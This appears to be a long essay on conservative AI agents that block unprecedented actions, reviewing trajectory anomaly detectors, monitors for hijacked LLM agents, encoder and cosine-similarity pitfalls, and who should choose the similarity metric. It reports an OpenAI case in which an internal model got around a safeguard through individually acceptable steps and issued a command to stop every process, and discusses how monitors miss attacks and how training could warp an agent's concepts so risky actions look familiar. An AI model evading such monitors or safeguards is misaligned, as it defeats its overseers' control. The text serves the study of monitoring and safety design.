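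When several agents work together, even a whole session may be too short a unit. A bookkeeping agent might read the payroll and save a summary in a shared folder, as it does every month. A correspondence agent might then attach the summary to an email to the contractor, as it often does with files in that folder. Each session has precedents, and someone would have to read the two records together to see that payroll information was disclosed to the contractor.

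### Detecting unusual trajectories

Researchers have begun to look for anomalies in the trajectories of language-model agents, meaning the full sequence of an agent's calls and their results. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, traced each request through every agent, tool and language model involved, so a single trace could span several agents. They collected traces from a stock-market assistant with three agents and a research-writing assistant with nine, and described each by 16 features, such as the number of steps and how long they took.

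One of their detectors learned only from normal traces, as a conservative agent's detector might have to. It classified 96% of the stock-market traces correctly and 90% of the research-writing ones. On the stock-market data it missed 16 of 438 anomalies, and its error rates imply about nine false alarms on some 270 normal traces. A detector that also learned from labelled anomalies did slightly better, with accuracies of 98% and 95%. (The article gives the total number of stock-market traces as 4,275, but its counts of normal and anomalous traces add up to 4,725, which also fits the size of the test set.)

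These results are good, but the labels made the task easier. A trace counted as anomalous if any agent or tool ran more than once, if an error occurred, or if the agents left the path that experts expected. Counts of tools and steps were among the most useful features, so the detectors may largely have been detecting repetition. Most of the anomalies they missed were short runs that took a slightly wrong path, and the payroll disclosure could easily be one of these.

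Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created the anomalies in *TrajAD* by inserting a mistake or a pointless detour into successful trajectories and having a language model continue from there. This produced 63,484 trajectories, half of them normal. They trained a small language model on most of these and tested it on the rest, where 82.9% of its alarms were correct (precision) and it caught 82.5% of the anomalies (recall). Similar models without the training had a recall of at most 69.6%, although the comparison did not include any large models. The trained model identified the faulty step in only 53.75% of cases. Finding the step matters because Liu and colleagues want the agent to go back to just before the mistake and try again, which is possible with a draft but not with an email it has sent.

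Some anomalies barely change the trajectory. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that a run in which an agent leaves something out has much the same shape as a successful one. If the agent deletes a folder but skips the backup, every call it makes may be familiar. A language model judge could notice the gap, but the evidence on such judges is mixed. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that they reach F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of up to 0.95. The *Structural Baselines* paper cites a study of runs that falsely appeared to succeed, in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

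*Trajectory Guard* also objects that judges, which take 556 to 734 milliseconds, are too slow for real-time use. That delay seems reasonable when a firm is about to delete its archive.

Zavrak tested how much the detection of attacks depends on how the same sessions are described. His main collection had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered tool inputs, outputs, or both. A detector that used only each tool's name, a numerical code for its arguments and the length of its response had an AUROC of 0.64. When it used numerical summaries of the content instead, its AUROC rose to 0.917, and a different kind of classifier reached 0.975. The graph of links between calls contributed little, since a similar network without it still reached 0.896.

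The content-based detector was much weaker when only the inputs had changed. In one test it caught 37% of 57 such attacks, compared with 87% of attacks that changed both inputs and outputs. For the firm's agent, a routine deletion and a ruinous one could differ only in a single path. But Zavrak trained his detectors on labelled attacks, so his results don't directly show how well comparison with a log of normal actions would reveal new ones.

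A further problem is that disasters are presumably rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that where the test data mixed both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. If a share $\pi$ of real sessions are attacks, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}},$$

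where TPR is the share of attacks that the detector flags and FPR the share of normal sessions that it flags.

Zavrak's best detector by AUROC flagged 92.7% of attacks and 7.1% of normal sessions. When 86% of sessions are attacks, as in his main collection, about 99% of its alarms are correct. If only 20 sessions in 1,000 were attacks, the same detector would raise about 19 correct alarms and 70 false ones, so only 21% of its alarms would be correct. At that same 2% attack rate, one of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one, despite an AUROC of 0.879. Its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the normal sessions looked suspicious.

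Detectors also performed poorly on tools that were not in their training data. When fewer than about half the calls in the test used familiar tools, the detectors' ranking reversed, partly because some represented an unknown tool by an input that training had never adjusted. A rule against unprecedented actions can avoid this problem by flagging every unfamiliar tool, but if the firm then replaces its email program, the agent will have to ask about every kind of message again. When Abbasi and colleagues tested their trained detectors on a second collection of agent runs, none ranked attacks better than chance.

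A monitor called AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either collection, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.930 on the second. It has a language model read the original request and a record of the agent's steps, then judge whether the newest step serves some purpose other than the user's. Even so, if 2% of sessions were attacks, fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct.

Zavrak scores sessions after they finish, as do Abbasi and colleagues. This is useful for an investigation, but a conservative agent needs the score before it acts.

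### OpenAI's monitor for long tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI reported on a monitor that can step in while an agent is working. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it. In one case, the model got around a safeguard through steps that could each look acceptable on their own.

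OpenAI then added what it calls trajectory-level monitoring. The monitor checks the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI gives no error rates and notes that the model would not necessarily repeat the same behaviour in a recreated situation. The first version of the monitor was deliberately conservative, and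 OpenAI has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards.

One of the misses shows how much a severity rating can depend on the description of the action. When every command on a machine hung, the model issued one that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out and had no effect. The incident was minor in its effects, but a firm that judged the command by what it normally does might rate it as more serious.

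A monitor of this kind could pause the payroll session before the agent sends the email, but only if it can determine that the contractor should not see the salaries. If the firm had hired the contractor to run its payroll, the agent would have good reason to send the file, and its calls could be identical.

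## Do semantic encodings judge novelty better than raw ones?

Under a raw encoding, nearly every long text or script counts as new. Templates and canonical forms help, but someone has to decide in advance which details they ignore. A learned encoder's training data mostly determine which details it ignores, but nobody has written those details down.

An encoder turns an input, such as a sentence or a camera image, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding or vector. Researchers usually get an encoder by training a neural network for another task, such as naming the object in a photograph or guessing a missing word. The network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, and the last layer gives the answer. Researchers use the numbers from an earlier layer as the embedding. Inputs that need similar answers tend to get similar numbers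 there, so the distance between two vectors can roughly measure how much the inputs differ in meaning.

### Cosine distance

The most common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity.

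Suppose an encoder describes each command by three numbers, which reflect how strongly it involves deletion, the archive and large folders. (Real encoders use hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning.) The proposed `rm -r /srv/archive/2019` gets the vector (3, 2, 1), an approved deletion of a temporary folder gets (3, 0, 1), and an approved move within the archive gets (0, 2, 1). The similarity between the proposal and the temporary deletion is

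$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 2 \times 0 + 1 \times 1}{\sqrt{14}\,\sqrt{10}} = \frac{10}{11.83} = 0.845,$$

so the distance is 0.155. The table shows what happens to the nearest precedent, and to the verdict at a threshold of 0.17, when the firm changes one coordinate of every vector.

| Change to every vector | Distance to the temporary deletion | Distance to the archive move | Nearest precedent | Verdict |
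|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 0.402 | Temporary deletion | Allow |
| Double the archive number | 0.380 | 0.191 | Archive move | Block |
| Add 5 to the folder-size number | 0.042 | 0.096 | Temporary deletion | Allow |

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, interpret cosine similarity as a sum of similarities along separate axes, which helps explain the first two rows. Deletion contributes 0.76 of the original 0.845 similarity, and folder size contributes the rest. The archive number contributes nothing because it is zero for the temporary folder, but it lengthens the proposal's vector. Doubling the archive number therefore reduces the other two contributions.

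Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a vector. A command encoded as (30, 20, 10) is at distance zero from one encoded as (3, 2, 1), so if length depended on how much data a command destroys, the distance would not reflect that difference.

Training does not always determine the scale of each coordinate. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove this for a simple kind of model that recommends items to users. The firm's counterpart would be a model that predicts which clerks will approve which actions. It gives each clerk and each action a vector, multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For a clerk with the vector (1, 1, 1), the archive deletion scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. If we double the archive number for every action and halve it for every clerk, the score is 3 + 4 × ½ + 1, which is still 6.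 This rescaling changes the nearest precedent without changing any of the predictions.

In symbols, the model's predictions depend on a product of two matrices, $AB^\top$, and for any diagonal matrix $D$ with no zeros on its diagonal,

$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top = AB^\top.$$

Steck and colleagues found that one common training objective does not determine $D$. In an extreme case, one choice of $D$ gives every pair of different items a similarity of exactly zero. Under a rule that used those vectors, only an item already in the log would have a precedent. Another common objective fixes the scale by penalising large numbers in each matrix separately, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether that scale is the best one for comparing meanings.

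They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five groups. Three moderate rescalings of the same trained model gave very different similarities between items. The proof covers only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, since different layers may have different penalties.

I find this convincing as a warning about vectors from a model trained for something else. It is less worrying for an encoder trained directly on cosine similarity, one of the remedies Steck and colleagues suggest, because rescaling a coordinate would then change the quantity that training optimises. Another remedy is to standardise the data before training the model, so that each column has the same spread. The firm might also try dividing each coordinate of the finished vectors by its spread in the log, so that doubling a coordinate would have no effect.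 But a coordinate that barely varies in the log would then count for much more, whether it marks a danger or a new way of naming folders.

Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found another problem with cosine similarity in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, which tested it on BERT, an early language model from Google. Compared with human judgments, it underestimated how similar frequent words were to other words and even to other uses of the same word. This held after they controlled for words with several meanings. If the same is true of an encoder for commands, the most routine commands could look less alike than they are.

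In the last row of the table, adding 5 to one coordinate makes all three vectors point in nearly the same direction, so even the archive move comes within the threshold. Researchers call an encoder anisotropic if its vectors favour some directions in this way. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check for whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given encoder. Reliability therefore differs between encoders, and a threshold that works for one may be useless for another.

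### Counting new screens in video games

An early comparison of raw and learned encodings came from researchers who wanted the opposite of a conservative agent. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, rewarded agents for finding new situations in video games. In state $s$ the agent received a bonus of

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(\phi(s))}},$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a code for the state, $n$ counts visits to states with that code, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. A conservative agent could use the same count but stop when it reached a state whose code had never occurred.

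To get a code from a screen, they turned the screen into a vector and recorded one bit for each of $k$ random directions, depending on whether the vector pointed along that direction or away from it. If two vectors are 1.8 degrees apart, each bit has a 1% chance of differing. The vectors then share a 16-bit code 85% of the time, a 256-bit code 8% of the time and a 512-bit code less than 1% of the time, so $k$ acts like a threshold for how similar two vectors must be to share a code.

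The researchers kept the learning algorithm fixed and tried three encodings. The first used the pixels. The second, designed by hand, divided the screen into squares and recorded the rough average colour of each. The third used the compressed images from an autoencoder, a network they trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. The table gives average scores after 50 million steps.

| Encoding | Freeway | Frostbite | Gravitar | Montezuma's Revenge | Solaris | Venture |
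|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No novelty bonus | 16.5 | 2,869 | 486 | 0 | 2,758 | 121 |
| Pixels | 31.6 | 4,683 | 468 | 0 | 2,897 | 263 |
| Hand-designed squares | 28.4 | 3,150 | 604 | 238 | 1,201 | 616 |
| Learned code | 33.5 | 5,214 | 482 | 75 | 4,467 | 445 |

The learned code beat the pixels in all six games, but by very little in Freeway and Gravitar, and the researchers ran it only three times per game. The hand-designed encoding did better than the learned one in three games and worse in the other three. With pixels, lengthening the code from 256 to 512 bits cut the score in Frostbite from 4,683 to 1,117, because trivial details made almost every screen look new, but raised the score in Venture from 263 to 306.

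In an experiment more relevant to safety, Tang and colleagues wrote a code by hand from the memory of the game Montezuma's Revenge, including the player's position and the room number. The agent scored 5,661. Its score fell to 1,672 when they added the positions of enemies in the first two rooms, which was lower than the 3,112 it scored when random numbers replaced those positions. The agent had collected bonuses by watching enemies from a distance, since each new arrangement of enemies counted as a new state.

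A conservative agent with the longer code would keep stopping to ask for help as the enemies moved. But enemies kill the player, so the best code for exploring leaves out information a safety rule would need. The exploring agent could still see the enemies and learn to dodge them, because only the novelty count ignored them. A blocking rule that relied on the count alone would have no information about the enemies.

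### Pixels and features

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, made a cleaner comparison on the image collections where Nalisnick and colleagues had found their awkward result. They trained the same type of normalizing flow once on pixels and once on features from EfficientNet, a classifier that had learned to name objects in ImageNet's large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the AUROC for telling familiar images from new ones.

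| Familiar images | New images | Flow on pixels | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 0.677 | 0.9999 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.063 | 0.9999 |
| Animals and vehicles | Celebrity faces | 0.560 | 0.9999 |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| House numbers | Celebrity faces | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | Animals and vehicles | 0.984 | 0.9998 |

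They also explain why the pixel version fails. Each layer of such a flow predicts some of the pixels from the others, and the flow gives the image a high density if the predictions are good. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any photograph, so a flow that has learned to use a pixel's neighbours can also predict pixels in pictures unlike those it trained on. Photographs of house numbers are especially easy to predict because they often contain large patches of one colour.

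The flow could have learned to tell the collections apart. When the researchers trained it to give one collection a high density and another a low one, it did so easily, though it still gave a third collection a density similar to that of the familiar images. They also prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of images outside the training data, there is another density that matches the first on every training image but is arbitrarily high on those other images. Both densities fit the training data equally well, so which one the flow learns depends on the design of the network.

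This is strong evidence that features can help a great deal, but they bring extra information. EfficientNet had already been trained on a huge number of labelled objects, whereas the pixel flow was trained on only one collection. The features also didn't solve the most famous case, since the flow still ranked about 27% of pairs of house numbers and CIFAR-10 images the wrong way round. Le Lan and Dinh's theorem about reversing density rankings applies to features as well as pixels, so the improvement depends on these particular features.

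More recent research supports a modest version of the same conclusion. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) repeats the comparison with a diffusion model fitted either to CIFAR-10 images or to their features from the classifier ResNet-18. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that densities over ResNet-18 features mostly perform about as well as the leading methods on a standard benchmark. It concludes that density scoring is "space-dependent" rather than flawed in itself. In Zavrak's tests on tool calls, which are closer to the firm's problem, summaries of content also worked much better than tool names and numerical codes.

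### Robots with a memory of ordinary scenes

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) applies the nearest-precedent rule to robots, using embeddings of ordinary scenes as the log. The system compares each stored scene with all the others and sets the threshold at the value that 95% of them would pass. A slower language model then assesses whether an anomaly is dangerous. In one test, a small drone flagged a keyboard on the ground, where it had never seen one before, and the language model correctly let the drone land.

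The researchers tested the alarm in a driving simulator on scenes that can fool a self-driving car, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard or a lorry carrying traffic lights. Some encoders received a text list of the objects in view, while CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, received the camera image.

| Encoder | What it received | Anomalies caught | False alarms on normal scenes |
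|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | List of objects | 95% | 5% |
| MPNet (110 million parameters) | List of objects | 69% | 5% |
| CLIP | Image | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP, with unfamiliar routes | Image | 99% | 57% |

The last row is the most useful for judging semantic encodings. In the main test, the log included ordinary scenes from the routes where the anomalies appeared. When the researchers removed those routes from the log, CLIP flagged more than half of all normal scenes. Its vectors mix a scene's appearance with its contents, so it treated unfamiliar streets as anomalies. An encoder described as semantic may therefore still react to details it was meant to ignore.

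Mistral's result looks much better, but the text encoders had an advantage because the researchers gave them a correct list of the objects, as if a reliable detector had produced it. Someone had already decided that objects mattered more than details such as the colour of the road, which the list left out.

In simpler tests with written scenes, Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with the share of ordinary concepts that the log covered, but only logarithmically with the number of scenes. The firm would therefore probably gain more from logging a few new kinds of approved action than from logging another thousand deletions of temporary folders. It also made little difference whether scenes were scored by cosine similarity or by Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the spread of the data. This somewhat weakens the worry about arbitrary scales, at least for those encoders,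 and suggests that the choice of encoder can matter more than the choice of metric.

Robotics researchers still use the rule. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) applies it to embeddings of a robot's camera images. The robot in *Adapting by Analogy* (2025) compares what it sees with stored observations by cosine similarity. If the score is too low, it asks an expert which familiar situation corresponds to the new one.

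But the nearest precedent may be a weak guide when the order of events matters. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, studied two-armed robots that plug in cables in a data centre. They trained a model only on successful runs to predict what would happen next, using images compressed by a pretrained encoder. They then used the model's uncertainty to detect failures.

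Ward and colleagues' method classified 92% of test runs correctly, compared with 66% for comparing each moment with its nearest safe example and 61% for scoring how badly an autoencoder reconstructed the images. The test included only 16 runs, so one run changes the result by six percentage points, and the gap between the last two methods could easily be chance. The methods also differ in more than their encodings, and Ward and colleagues think theirs did well because it takes recent history into account.

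A single moment may reveal little. In one example, the model's uncertainty rose just before the robot dropped a cable, then returned to normal once the cable was out of view, because a robot with empty grippers and no cable in sight looks like one that hasn't started work. An agent that has deleted the archive might look just as ordinary a minute later.

### What an encoder leaves out

If an encoder gives two actions the same vector, no metric or threshold can separate them. In symbols, if $\phi(a) = \phi(b)$, then

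$$d(\phi(a), \phi(p)) = d(\phi(b), \phi(p))$$

for every precedent $p$ and every distance $d$. Most encoders don't give different inputs exactly the same vector, but they can put them so close together that any practical threshold treats them as the same.

Which differences an encoding keeps depends largely on what its training rewarded. Training a network to label photographs "lorry" doesn't reward it for recording whether the lorry's load is secure. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce every pixel, but it is rewarded only slightly for recording a small object, which affects few of them. Tang and colleagues shrank their screens to 52 by 52 pixels, so an enemy covering ten pixels would fill less than 0.4% of the screen. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits unknown biases from the pretrained encoder.

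Text encoders may miss changes to negations, numbers and names. "Pay the invoice" and "Do not pay the invoice" tend to occur in the same sorts of conversation, so an encoder that learns mainly from surrounding text may encode them similarly. A one-word change can also have less effect on the encoding of a longer message. Suppose an encoder averages one vector per word, and the vectors for different words have equal length and are at right angles to one another. Replacing one word with a new one in a message of $n$ different words then gives a cosine distance of $1/n$. Changing Dana to Dan moves a ten-word email by 0.1 but a hundred-word email by only 0.01.

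Modern encoders use context and can do much better than this, but some dilution may remain. In the driving tests, MPNet's accuracy fell as scenes contained more objects, while Mistral's did not.

The firm could test its own encoder with sets of three messages: one from the log, a paraphrase of it that should count as familiar, and a near copy of it that should count as novel.

| Difference | Approved message | Should be close | Should be far |
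|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Do not pay Halvorsen yet." | "Please hold off on paying Halvorsen." | "Do pay Halvorsen now." |
| Number | "Please pay Halvorsen £120." | "We owe Halvorsen £120, so please settle it." | "Please pay Halvorsen £120,000." |
| Name | "Send the contract to Dana." | "Dana needs the contract. Could you send it?" | "Send the contract to Dan." |

Write $a$ for the approved message, $a'$ for the paraphrase and $a''$ for the near copy. The encoder passes with threshold $\theta$ if every row satisfies

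$$d(\phi(a), \phi(a')) \le \theta < d(\phi(a), \phi(a'')).$$

No threshold will work if any paraphrase is further from its original than the near copy is. An encoding with this problem could still score well on average in a general similarity test, because the test may contain few pairs that differ only in a payee's name.

For known risks, it is easier to keep the raw details alongside the embedding. The firm could compare recipients, amounts and file paths by separate rules, use the encoder only for free text, and treat an action as familiar only if every comparison finds a precedent. As with any finer description, the drawback is that more actions would count as new. The rules would also cover only the details that someone had thought to keep.

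### Do good encoders end up alike?

A more optimistic view is that the choice of encoder will matter less as encoders improve, because good ones converge on similar representations of the world. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has defended a version of this called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details about one part of the world make no difference far away. For instance, the motion of each molecule in a room has almost no effect on anyone outside it, but the temperature may affect the heating bill. Wentworth expects many kinds of mind to learn the same summaries, such as temperature, because they contain the information that stays useful at a distance.

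*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known version in machine learning. They argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. Their main evidence is that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. One argument for expecting this convergence is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task.

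If they are right, this would partly answer Goodman. Some similarities would be better than others because any successful learner ends up with them. Two firms that bought encoders from different companies would therefore tend to find the same precedents.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the usual test of whether two models place the same items close together. With 1,000 captioned photographs, we could find each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest in a language model, then count how many the two lists share. Unrelated models would share about 1% by chance. Sharing 20% would be good evidence of a common structure, but eight in ten neighbours would still differ, and a blocking rule depends on the very nearest ones.

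In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenge the hypothesis on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) interprets their result to mean that the apparent agreement between models may partly reflect chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when researchers measure similarity by shared nearest neighbours. It also notes that there is no agreement on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

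Other critics object to the idea itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the probability distribution of events in the world is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. It defends the weaker claim that embeddings of different kinds of data share some semantic structure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. If a signal in someone's brain occurs when she sees a horse, and also when she sees a cow on a dark night, correlations alone can't determine whether it represents only horses or also cows in the dark. Similarly, if every archive folder in the training data was large, two encoders might agree perfectly on a feature even though it is unclear whether the feature means "archive" or "large". They could then disagree about the first small archive folder.

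*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points to another qualification. Under the hypothesis, representations converge "up to some transform". If the transform is a rotation, or the same rescaling of every coordinate, all cosine similarities stay the same. If it stretches one coordinate or shifts every vector, the firm's nearest precedent or verdict may change, as in the first table. Two encoders could therefore contain the same information and still produce different results for the firm.

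### Whether agreement would protect the archive

Even complete convergence might not make an encoding safe. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues have in mind an embedding whose products reproduce pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two events occur together than chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

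Suppose that out of 1,000 working sessions, 100 include a deletion, 50 include a warning that the disk is nearly full, and 20 include both. If the two events were independent, we would expect only five sessions with both, so the PMI is $\log 4$, or about 1.4, and the product of their two vectors would be fairly large. Destroying the only copy of a record would affect a deletion's vector only if it changed which other events tended to occur with the deletion in the data, and most such losses have no visible effect for years, if ever.

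Tests of convergence would also be unlikely to reveal such a gap. If ten of 10,000 test items concerned only copies, two encoders could disagree on all ten, match on the rest and still score 99.9%. It would be worse for the firm if the two encoders agreed on all 10,000 items because both treated a folder with a backup the same as a folder without one, since the second encoder would then be no use as a check on the first.

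Wentworth's argument suggests that a very good model of the firm might well represent whether a folder holds the only copy of a contract, because that fact can still matter far away, for example to a court two years later. The model would need to receive more than the text of the command. But the distance between two vectors depends on thousands of coordinates, so this fact might have very little effect on it. The firm could train a small classifier to recover the fact from the vectors, but it would need labelled examples of commands that destroyed an only copy, so someone would have to recognise the danger first.

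## Who should choose the similarity metric?

Even if an encoder records whether a folder has a backup, somebody has to decide how much that should count when the agent looks for a precedent. This decision is partly about values, because every metric leads to some mistakes, and the people who choose the metric may not be the ones who suffer from them.

### What a mistake costs

The argument comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a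 hypothesis inductive risk.

A blocking rule risks an error with every action, because it classifies the action as either close enough to a harmless one or not. It raises a false alarm if it flags a harmless action. It misses a novelty if it allows an action that does a new kind of harm because it counts that action as close enough to a harmless one.

Suppose the firm tests two metrics on 10,000 proposed actions. The lax one compares only command names, and the strict one also gives weight to directories. The lax metric raises 50 false alarms and misses three harmful novel actions, while the strict one raises 500 and misses one. Each false alarm costs £2 of a clerk's time.

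| Cost of one missed novelty | Total cost, lax metric | Total cost, strict metric |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | £400 | £1,100 |
| £450 | £1,450 | £1,450 |
| £5,300 | £16,000 | £6,300 |

Now suppose that each missed novelty destroys a customer's record, which costs the firm £300 and the customer £5,000. If the firm counts only its own costs, the lax metric costs it £1,000 and the strict one £1,300. Choosing the lax metric saves the firm £300 but costs its customers an extra £10,000.

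Under a given similarity metric, raising the threshold for flagging an action as novel produces fewer false alarms but more missed novelties. Changing the metric can also change who is harmed by the errors. For example, a metric that gave a lot of weight to the size of a payment and little to the recipient of an email would protect the firm's money better than its customers' privacy.

Some philosophers object that a scientist can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. A developer could likewise report distances and let the firm choose the threshold. Rudner replied that anyone who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability. That seems too quick, since believing a number is different from acting on it. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, agrees that Rudner's critics were partly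 right, but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

Douglas's answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* fits the firm's case better. Douglas argues that scientists also take risks when they choose a method or classify their data, and that people who receive only the final result cannot reconsider those choices. A clerk who sees only that a command lies 0.155 from its nearest precedent cannot tell that the developer gave the archive very little weight.

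One of her examples concerns dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats they had dosed with dioxin, and it became central to American regulation. Pathologists have classified the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. They counted a different number of tumours each time.

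The seven pathologists in 1990 used new categories meant to make the classification clearer. They still disagreed, so they voted, and four votes out of seven counted as a consensus. Their results led Maine to relax its rules.

Douglas argues that when slides leave room for doubt, pathologists should weigh the consequences of error. Calling every doubtful growth harmless risks exposing the public to too much dioxin, while calling them all cancerous risks making industry pay for needless precautions. But she doesn't think pathologists may conclude that a tumour is there because they want to find one. Similarly, the firm may give a customer's loss more weight when it decides which deletions to treat as alike, but doing so gives it no evidence about whether a backup exists.

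### Developer, firm, regulator or customer

The developer is an obvious candidate to choose the metric, because it usually supplies the encoder and may see how the agent behaves at many firms. If the agent causes an accident at one firm, the developer can change the metric for all the others. But the developer doesn't know which of a firm's folders matter, and it may lose sales if its agent asks too many questions.

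The firm knows its folders much better. But each false alarm burdens the firm immediately, whereas a missed novelty may go unnoticed for years, so the firm will be tempted to loosen the rule. As the example of the lost records shows, it may also fail to count losses to other people.

A regulator can count those losses, but it writes rules for thousands of firms whose normal behaviour differs. Forrest and colleagues found that even the same printing program can behave differently at two sites. A regulator would therefore struggle to list normal actions for every firm. It could more easily name a few effects that firms must always treat as new, such as destroying the last copy of a medical record.

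Customers are better placed to say which outcomes they would mind than to judge which commands are alike. They may have the most to lose, and some will know things that nobody at the firm knows, such as that a letter in the archive is a man's only proof of where he used to work. But few of them can read a shell command. They also want different things. One may need the firm to keep his file for a lawsuit, while another wants hers erased.

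None of these candidates has both the knowledge and the incentives to choose well alone, so it seems sensible to divide the work. Customers and regulators could name the losses that matter, the firm could identify the folders and recipients involved, and the developer could measure how often the metric misses each kind of loss. However, this arrangement covers only losses that somebody has thought to name.

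### The agent's own concepts

The agent's own model of the world might fill some of that gap. On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests defining conservatism relative to the AI's current world-model and concepts. An agent that has learned how firms work may distinguish a sole copy from a spare one without being told to, and its concepts can change when the firm's software changes.

Yudkowsky adds a second test for actions that pass the first. Suppose the firm asks the agent to free as much disk space as possible, and the agent finds 10,000 plans that it classes as familiar. If 9,999 of them free less than five gigabytes and one frees 900, that plan stands out in the amount of space freed, which is what the agent is trying to maximise. Under his definition the plan would be exceptional, and so not conservative, despite its precedents. He sees a possible difficulty, which is that any plan is special in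 having been chosen by the AI. A careless version of the test would therefore flag everything.

His warning about loopholes applies here too. Suppose ten of the 10,000 plans are ruinous and the agent, using its own concepts, wrongly classes them as familiar. If it picked a plan at random, it would pick a ruinous one once in 1,000 times. But if the ruinous plans free the most space, an agent that chooses the plan that frees the most space will pick a ruinous one every time. The second test may not help, because there are ten such plans and so none of them is unique.

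Using the agent's own concepts makes this worse in two ways. The agent plans and checks its plans with the same concepts, so if those concepts don't reflect that the archive matters, the check will not reveal the mistake. Training might also distort the concepts. If a developer rewards the agent for finishing tasks and penalises it for asking questions, the agent can earn more reward if its concepts change so that risky actions look familiar. The developer could instead compare actions using a frozen copy of the model, but the copy would gradually go out of date.

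It seems better to let the agent's concepts add alarms but not cancel them. The firm then benefits if the agent's model correctly identifies a folder as holding the only copy of some data, and the other checks still apply if the model is wrong about the archive.

### Asking people which actions are alike

Whoever chooses the metric could fit it to other people's judgments of similarity. People find it hard to rate how similar two things are, or to say whether they are similar at all, so researchers often show them three things and ask which two are most alike.

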